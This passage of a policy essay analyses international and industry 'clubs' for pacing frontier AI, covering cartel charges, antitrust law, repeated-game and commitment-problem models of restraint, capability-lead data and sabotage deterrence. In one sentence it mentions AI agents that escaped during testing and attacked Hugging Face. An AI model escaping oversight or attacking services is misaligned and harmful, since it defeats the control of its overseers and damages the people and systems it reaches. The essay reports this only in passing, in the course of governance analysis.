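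The claim that companies will ignore rules they did not help to write is weaker. Many developers that voluntarily signed the Seoul commitments missed the deadline, whereas a company that breaks a law risks fines or losing a market. A vote might make companies more willing to comply, but governments can achieve more by legislating. Where a company's home government refuses to legislate, as Washington has so far, the company's own promise may be the only one available, and other states would be sensible to accept it.

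The ITU's arrangement best suits a club that wants developers' knowledge without giving them control. Its weakness is that a company needs its own government's approval to join. If an AI club copied that rule, Washington could decide which frontier developers the other members could hear from, and might have kept Amodei out of a meeting where he meant to ask for the standards Washington opposed. The club could instead let a majority of its members admit a developer, as long as testifying did not require the developer to break the law at home.

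## The charge that an AI club is a cartel

Critics expect a frontier AI club, whether formed by states or companies, to become a cartel that limits output or entry for its members' gain. If the club gave developers a seat, competing companies would discuss how fast each should improve its products. Companies in most industries risk prosecution for doing this.

The charge against states is that the few governments that control advanced chips and models could sell only to countries that accept their rules, and that a country that started late might never build a rival industry. In September 2026 China's state-owned Global Times made this accusation against a plan by Dario Amodei of Anthropic to slow AI development. The newspaper saw the plan as an attempt to curb China through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered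 the Hardest Test*.

Critics charge that an agreement among AI companies to slow down limits output and protects their lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told developers to stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). The column treats Amodei's wish for the US government to mediate such talks "for antitrust reasons" as evidence for Sacks's charge. But a company with honest motives would also ask for this if it were cautious about legal risk.

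### Why safety agreements and cartels look alike

Suppose the leading developers could sell 10 million subscriptions at $20 a month or 8 million at $30. If they agree to serve only 8 million customers, their monthly revenue rises from $200 million to $240 million and their computing costs fall. The result is the same whether they cut supply to repair a dangerous flaw or to make money, so higher prices alone do not prove that they are a cartel.

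Safety rules can also keep newcomers out. An audit that costs $10 million is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up. The newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company helping to set a safety threshold can influence whether a competitor's model meets it.

The terms of an agreement are more useful to examine than the motives of its supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers for profit. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies this to Amodei and argues that he is both. Even if that is right, his fear may be sincere and well founded.

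| Question | Safety agreement | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Anyone who meets published conditions | Members can turn away a qualified rival |
| Do limits follow a measured risk? | They change with test results and bind members too | They outlast the danger or fall mainly on outsiders |
| Who keeps the gains? | Members share any extra profit | Members keep it |
| Who reviews the rules? | An outside body that can change them | The members |

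China limited its exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and said it was conserving a scarce resource. The World Trade Organization ruled against it in 2014, partly because China had not restrained its own industry in a comparable way. American chip controls would be hard to defend by that standard if their only justification were the danger of frontier training, since they leave American developers free to train models of any size.

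### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

After India's 1974 nuclear test, a group of supplier states agreed on common terms for nuclear exports and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had made its plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use. The suppliers also had reason to worry about one another's exports. France was arranging to sell Pakistan and South Korea plants for extracting plutonium, and West Germany promised Brazil technology for the whole fuel cycle. The group published its guidelines in 1978, and since 1992 its members have generally required buyers that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities.

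Developing countries had given up nuclear weapons under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful technology. They objected that a few rich suppliers had then met in secret and added conditions to that bargain. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, has complained of undue restrictions ever since.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has grown from seven members to 48 and admitted China in 2004, so it is not closed to competitors. But it decides by consensus, so any one member can keep a candidate out. India applied in 2016, and China has opposed its admission because India has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

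The limits mostly follow a real risk, since they are strictest for equipment that can produce material for bombs. The clearest exception came in 2008, when the United States persuaded the group to let members sell to India even though India keeps some facilities closed to inspectors. The decision opened a large market to American, French and Russian reactor builders.

The group does not fix prices or divide up customers, and its members still compete for reactor contracts. Some have given up income for safety, as France did when it abandoned the Pakistani sale in 1978. Judging by its terms, the group is a safety agreement with some favouritism. Its main weakness is that excluded states have no body to appeal to.

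A chip club modelled on the group would attract stronger complaints. Most countries can run a nuclear power station without a plant for extracting plutonium, but the same chips can train a harmless translation system or a dangerous agent. A club that withheld all advanced chips would therefore block much harmless work. It could answer part of the charge by restricting only very large clusters, or by renting outsiders computing power for approved uses.

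### The 2026 calls for pacing

A letter from employees of AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier", could not restrain anyone by itself, since employees cannot commit their employers. Amodei (2026) linked to it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and set out a three-step plan. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He does not want to halt training.

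Anthropic took the first step alone by promising evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, nearly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and report incidents. The promise limits nobody's output, and any rival can copy it. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls the promise credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up confidentiality.

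Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Having a public body choose and pay the evaluators would answer both complaints about independence.

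The cartel charge is strongest against the second step, in which developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Il Foglio says these limits include capability thresholds and computing budgets. A threshold can be tied to a measured risk, because it takes effect when a model fails a test. But a computing budget would restrict companies even if their models passed every test, so it needs a separate justification, for instance that the tests miss too much.

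Amodei writes that coordination would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He has to offer something like this, because companies will not slow down if a rival will overtake them. But members of a cartel get the same assurance. The agreement would be easier to defend if members had to spend what they saved on safety research that everyone could use.

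In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, but Amodei would keep restricting China's access to chips. China would therefore have to accept limits and verification without gaining the main benefit a club can offer, which lends some support to the Global Times' complaint. Amodei answers that an authoritarian state must not build the most powerful AI first. People can accept this security argument without believing that the arrangement is fair to China.

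Elon Musk endorsed the essay but proposed a weaker version of its plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Customers would lose products while the companies kept the capabilities. Withholding them would protect people from misuse, but it would do little about agents that escape during testing, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

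In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned to legislation, proposing risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, general pacing, and speed limits to keep AI from taking over the work of building its successors. A legislature would then set the rules and could hear from smaller rivals first. But legislation does not rule out a cartel. According to Townhall, the American board that regulated airlines approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

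### What competition law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm, but they normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their purpose. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that courts could treat a coordinated pause this way. Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might refuse to count safety. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

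Felstead applies the law to a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, if a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it, other developers would pause work on similar models, and all would resume once the danger was under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk rises, because one company's failed test still halts the others. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. Like any coalition, it lasts only if members expect the others to comply, but the promises, inspections and penalties that reassure them would also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement existed.

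AI users in Florida and California have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, over an alleged public agreement to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be what the companies' leaders said in public. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, as Outlook India reported, and Musk suggested holding back new capabilities, which would limit output if companies did it together. But neither statement commits a company to a particular limit, and OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators does not restrict output. Companies are still nervous about such suits because private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can win three times their losses.

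European law goes further in one respect, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids agreements that limit "technical development" as well as production. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in discussing pricing algorithms, that enforcers need not prove a formal agreement if they can show concerted practices or exchanges of information. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had not fixed prices, and their agreement made cars dirtier than they could have been. A pact to slow AI would also limit technical development, but its purpose would be to reduce harm.

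In *AI & antitrust* (2021), the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, who later designed the Secure Chips Agreement, considered 14 ways for AI developers to cooperate and concluded that several could infringe Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. An agreement is exempt if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and leaves substantial competition in place. Applying these conditions comes close to asking whether the limits are tied to a risk and who keeps the gains. Developers would have to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and could learn years later that the Commission disagrees.

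American exemptions are narrower. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act makes courts weigh the benefits of joint research and reduces damages for companies that notify the government, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls existing protections of this kind only partial. Companies may lobby together for a law even if it would hurt their competitors. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can authorise voluntary agreements for national defence, which the antitrust authorities monitor. FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The power might suit a short AI emergency better than a standing limit on progress.

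Amodei has called for a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad one. Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with worried developers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under Biden, agreed that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption.

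These assurances cover the easier cases. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets competitors share technical information about cyberattacks, which would apply to the warnings that Frontier Model Forum members exchange. Mondaq points out that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC began consulting on replacements. New guidelines would help, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

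Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute ordering developers to stop at defined thresholds, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Each member of a club of states could pass such a statute, but competition law would then offer little protection if the club really were a cartel. In 1981 an American appeals court declined to rule on a case against OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states that openly limited output to raise prices, because doing so would have interfered with foreign governments' policy. Excluded countries would have to rely on trade law or any right of review the club gave them.

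### The case for open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to fear such clubs. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind of seeking rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Free open models limit what closed developers can charge. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could comply with a duty to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model, but a developer that has already published its model could not. Townhall puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones and argues that they will catch up unless Washington prevents it.

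The four-month gap is also a reason for closed developers to want open ones in the agreement. If only closed developers paused for six months, and open ones kept improving at the same speed, the open models would catch up after four months and then take the lead. The closed companies would lose their advantage, and the pause would not keep dangerous capabilities from the public for long. In practice open developers might slow down too, since some of them learn from the closed models. Still, the closed companies have both commercial and safety motives for including open developers, and outsiders cannot easily separate the two.

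The reply to open developers is that nobody can recall a published model. If a closed model helps people make a pathogen, its developer can block those requests the same day. With an open model, users can strip out the safeguards and keep their copies, so a club has a good reason to test open models before publication and stop the release of any that fail.

That does not justify restricting models because they are open. A club could apply one capability test to everyone, exempt models well below the danger level, and use fees from large developers to pay for small developers' tests. It should also reconsider each refusal. If a club blocked an open model because the model could exploit flaws in hospital software, and hospitals later fixed those flaws, the club should let the developer publish it. If members kept the ban while selling the same capability themselves, they would find it hard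 to deny that they were running a cartel.

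## Whether a club survives rapid shifts in capability

A club with fair rules can still fall apart if one member expects to get far ahead of the others. Member governments limit their own AI because they expect to benefit from each other's restraint for years. If one of them could gain a decisive capability lead within months, those later benefits would count for less.

### When restraint pays

Game theorists study this problem with a repeated game. Suppose two governments agree to limit frontier training. In each period, each gets a reward R if both keep the agreement and a smaller reward P if both race. A government that cheats while the other complies gets T, the largest reward, but only for one period. The other government then finds out, and both race from then on. Each government values the next period's rewards at a fraction w of this period's.

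Keeping the agreement for ever is worth R + wR + w²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − w). Cheating brings T now and P in every later period, which adds up to T + wP/(1 − w). Restraint is at least as good as cheating if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a member gains immediately by cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus what the member loses in each later period.

Suppose a government receives a payoff of 3 each round while everyone keeps the agreement, and 1 each round after it collapses. If breaking the agreement yields a one-time payoff of 5, the government will keep it only if it values the next round's payoff at least 0.5 times as much as the current round's. If breaking it yields 11, that weight must be at least 0.8. A government with a weight of 0.9 would comply in both cases.

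If there is also a 20% chance in each period that one side's lead ends the game and leaves both sides with nothing afterwards, the weight on future rewards falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, because those rewards arrive only if the game continues. That is still enough to sustain restraint when T is 5 but not when T is 11, even though neither government has become more hostile or less patient.

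This result assumes that the danger exists even while both governments comply, for example because a new algorithm could give someone the lead despite a limit on compute. If only racing created the danger, the danger would help hold the agreement together. With T at 11, keeping the agreement would be worth 30 and cheating would be worth less than 14. Governments therefore have good reason to comply if they expect a race to ruin them both, but much less if they expect a breakthrough to decide the outcome even when both comply. A government that expected to win and keep the prize would have even less.

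Whether restraint holds also depends on how quickly members detect cheating. Suppose T is 11, each period lasts three months, and there is no risk of a sudden end. If cheating goes unnoticed for six months, the relevant weight is 0.9², or 0.81, and restraint just holds. After nine months, the weight is 0.73 and restraint fails.

### Powell's commitment problem

The repeated game treats the two governments as equally strong. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers what happens when one is growing stronger. War destroys part of what states fight over, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. That division is hard to maintain because a rising state can promise to be generous later, but will want to renegotiate once it is stronger. The declining state foresees this and may fight while it still has the advantage.

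Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side has received what it could secure by force. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them, leaving the winner with 80 a year. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning today, so the declining state has a 70% chance and can expect 56 a year from fighting now.

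If the rising state's chance of winning a war will grow to 50%, it will be able to demand 40 a year. The declining state will keep 60, so it prefers to wait. If the chance will grow to 60%, the rising state will be able to demand 48, leaving the declining state only 52, so a patient declining state will fight now. In this example, any rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war.

Powell applies the same reasoning to coups and civil wars, and it also fits milder measures. A government that fears being overtaken in AI could cut off its rival's chips or damage its data centres. These measures do much less damage than war, so a smaller shift can provoke them. If a measure destroyed only 5% of the benefits, a shift of little more than five points would be enough. American chip controls may be an example, since supporters defend them partly as a way to stop China from catching up.

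The problem is harder when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, as they did over Czechoslovakia in 1938. Advanced chips are such a source, because a rival that gets them can demand more later. But Powell finds that a concession leads to conflict only if it causes a large jump in power. A club could therefore supply a rival with chips in small batches more safely than it could hand over a model able to speed up AI research.

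Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises a qualification by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. If a state's military investments are fully visible and take time to add to its power, its rivals can deter them in advance, and the shift never happens. War requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. In AI, rivals can see a large data centre long before it is finished, but they may learn of a better algorithm only after someone has used it. A lead that depends on larger data centres is therefore easier to manage than one that depends on better algorithms.

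### Prussia and the end of the Concert

*Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) argues that the Concert of Europe enforced itself because no power could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Britain and Russia, the two strongest powers, had got most of what they wanted at the Congress of Vienna in 1815. France and Prussia were less satisfied, but any land they seized would have harmed neighbours able to fight back. The paper argues that a threat deters only if carrying it out would benefit the state that makes it and hurt the target badly enough. The Concert had no common police force, so it relied on whichever powers an offender had injured to respond.

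Dissatisfied powers sometimes tested these threats. In 1840 France supported the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman sultan, and the other four powers made an agreement without it. France mobilised almost half a million soldiers, but its king refused to fight, and France rejoined the Concert the next year. In 1850 Prussia tried to organise a German union under its leadership. Austria mobilised and issued an ultimatum, and Prussia gave way at Olmütz.

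Slantchev compares two crises over Schleswig, a duchy that Denmark wanted to absorb. In 1848 Prussia sent troops, and Russia, with British and French support, pressed it to accept an armistice. In 1864 Prussia and Austria drove the Danes out and nobody stopped them. Russia had since lost the Crimean War, resented the peace terms, and no longer wanted to defend the European settlement. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–1871, and a united Germany became one of the powers.

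Slantchev mostly blames Russia's withdrawal, but he doubts that the Concert could have contained Prussia for much longer. At Vienna, Prussia had received lands on the Rhine that seemed almost useless but contained the coal on which it industrialised fifty years later. Comparing the two Schleswig crises does not show which cause mattered more, because by 1864 Prussia was stronger and Austria had become its partner. Haass and Kupchan concede in Al Majalla that the Concert failed to prevent the wars of German unification.

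An AI club could fail if the states that enforce its rules lost interest, and the United States changed its position on guardrails within two months in 2026. It could also fail if a member outgrew the share it accepted at the start. A bargain based on today's chips could become unfair if developers learned to train frontier models with far fewer of them, or if electricity became the main constraint. Prussia's rise took about half a century, which gave the other powers time to adjust, though they did not use it well.

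### How fast positions change now

Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

A later edition of Epoch AI's data, which includes models released in August 2026, lists 13 record-setting models since September 2024. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. The lead passed from one company to another five times, and Google held it for only 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days at the end of that year.

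Some of these changes are too small to mean much. Epoch's earlier edition scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. The later edition put Claude Fable 5 ahead, at 162.5 to 161.7. The margin of error for each model is several points, so nobody can say with confidence which company was ahead.

The ranking of countries has been much more stable. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026.

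China's position still moves within that range. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot announced in July 2026, matched the American frontier of about five months earlier. By late November the gap seemed to be widening, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Two likely causes were new American limits on renting chips abroad and American companies making it harder to train other models on their models' answers, a practice called distillation.

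| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Kimi K3 behind the frontier, July 2026 (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| GLM 5.3 behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware) | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese models if the new restrictions bite (Tom's Hardware) | Up to 9 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |

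Other reports show only a small performance gap between US and Chinese models. Caixin Global (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. These figures can be consistent with the lags in the table, because a small difference in score can take months to close. On Epoch's index, Kimi K3 scored about 3% lower than Claude Fable 5, which amounts to over four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

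Most of these lags measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. A government considering a pause needs to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimates this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In the central estimates, Chinese developers match it about nine months after its release, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months. These estimates are rough because they project the recent progress of two Chinese companies and rely on an estimated score for Mythos.

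A lag of a few months is becoming more important because AI systems improve so much in that time. scaling01 reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead of its rival can complete tasks more than three times as long, and the length of tasks that frontier models can complete grows eightfold in a year.

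### Companies and states

A club of states could mostly ignore the contest between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because all three are subject to American law and the United States remains in front whichever of them leads. An agreement among companies is vulnerable to that contest, because each signatory has to consider that it might lose first place by holding back for seven weeks.

China's developers also overtake one another. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. On Epoch AI's scores, the best Chinese model came from Moonshot in January 2026 and then, by July, from Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Moonshot again. An agreement with any one of these companies could have lost most of its value within weeks. The Chinese government could bind all of them, which is a good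 reason to give it China's seat.

Anthropic's safety policy offers a small example of restraint that depends on relative position. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 a new version of the policy dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The old promise required the company to stop even while its rivals continued, an outcome worse for it than any in the repeated game above.

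The new rule is more believable, but it may never apply. If every company adopted it, only one with a clear lead would pause, and only until it lost that lead. When the top two models score within each other's margin of error, no company would have to pause. But this was one company's voluntary policy, and governments have more ways to get rivals to pause too.

Yet Amodei reasons about countries in much the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will "pull ahead". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the required lead keeps growing because people there fear China's other strengths, real or imagined. David Sacks, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American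 chips*, showed this attitude when he said the United States is only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts". Amodei would use such a lead to work on safety, but Sacks treats it as a reason not to slow down at all.

### What could make a club last longer

A club could prepare for shifts in capability by reviewing its seats regularly, sharing the leader's models, tying limits to capability, or relying on members' threats to sabotage anyone who breaks away. The repeated game shows roughly how the last three would work. The table starts from the case where restraint failed, with R at 3, P at 1 and T at 11.

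| Change | T | R | Weight needed | Weight available | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Fails |
| Shared access makes a lead less valuable | 5 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Holds |
| Capability limits cut the chance of a sudden end from 20% to 5% | 11 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.86 | Holds |
| Sabotage leaves half of all cheats with a reward of 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.72 | Holds |
| The same, but members also attack one another by mistake | 6 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | Fails |

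Regular reviews of members' benefits would address Slantchev's requirement that each member's benefits match its strength. The measure of strength would have to change slowly. A seat reserved for the company with the best model would have moved five times between September 2024 and June 2026, and Google would have held it for 16 days at one point. A country's share of compute over several years would be steadier, though it would reward members for building more data centres. Members that become weaker will also resist a review. The same five countries have held the UN Security Council's permanent seats since 1945, and each can veto a change. An automatic formula would avoid the need for a vote, but it would adjust benefits only after power had shifted, and the declining state Powell describes acts before then.

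If the leader shares its models, a member has less to gain by getting ahead, and the others have less to lose. But a stronger party may break its promise to keep sharing. Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 without consulting anyone. Keeping copies in several member countries would make the promise more credible, but it would also create more places from which the models could be stolen. Access to a finished model also does not let members train the next one. Sharing between rivals is riskier still, because a model that helps China's researchers would strengthen the country that Washington fears.

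Unlike limits on compute, limits on what a model can do, such as designing a pathogen or automating AI research, would not become outdated as algorithms improve. They would also make a sudden decisive lead less likely. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states do not reassure their rivals more often by restricting their own future strength, as some have done by accepting demilitarised zones or abandoning arms programmes. In AI, one reason is that the leader would reach the limit first and have to wait while its rivals caught up, which would take China about nine months on scaling01's estimates. The United States would accept this only if it believed that China would stop at the same point.

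Members could preserve the leader's advantage by giving it a higher limit, but then the follower would object. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe that the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable,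 they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and give rivals enough information to avoid attacking by mistake.

The idea resembles Slantchev's Concert, in which injured powers enforced the rules themselves, and it needs no trust or treaty. But it only weakly meets his two conditions for a credible threat. A government might not benefit from bombing a nuclear power's data centre, given the possible consequences. The attack might also achieve little if the trained model had already been copied elsewhere. Cyberattacks are easier to threaten, but because the attacker risks so little, a government could launch one over a fairly small shift in capability.

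Another serious danger is that a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, because rivals can watch a large training run more easily than they can judge what it will produce. In the table, mistaken attacks are enough to undo the benefit of sabotage, because they make compliance less rewarding. Sabotage can also favour whoever strikes first. In Powell's model, with a fifth of the benefits at stake in a fight, neither side can safely wait if striking first instead of second raises its chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

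Threats of sabotage would mostly restrain the United States and China. Japan or Germany would gain little from being able to damage an American data centre, because they would lose the alliance their security depends on if they used that ability.
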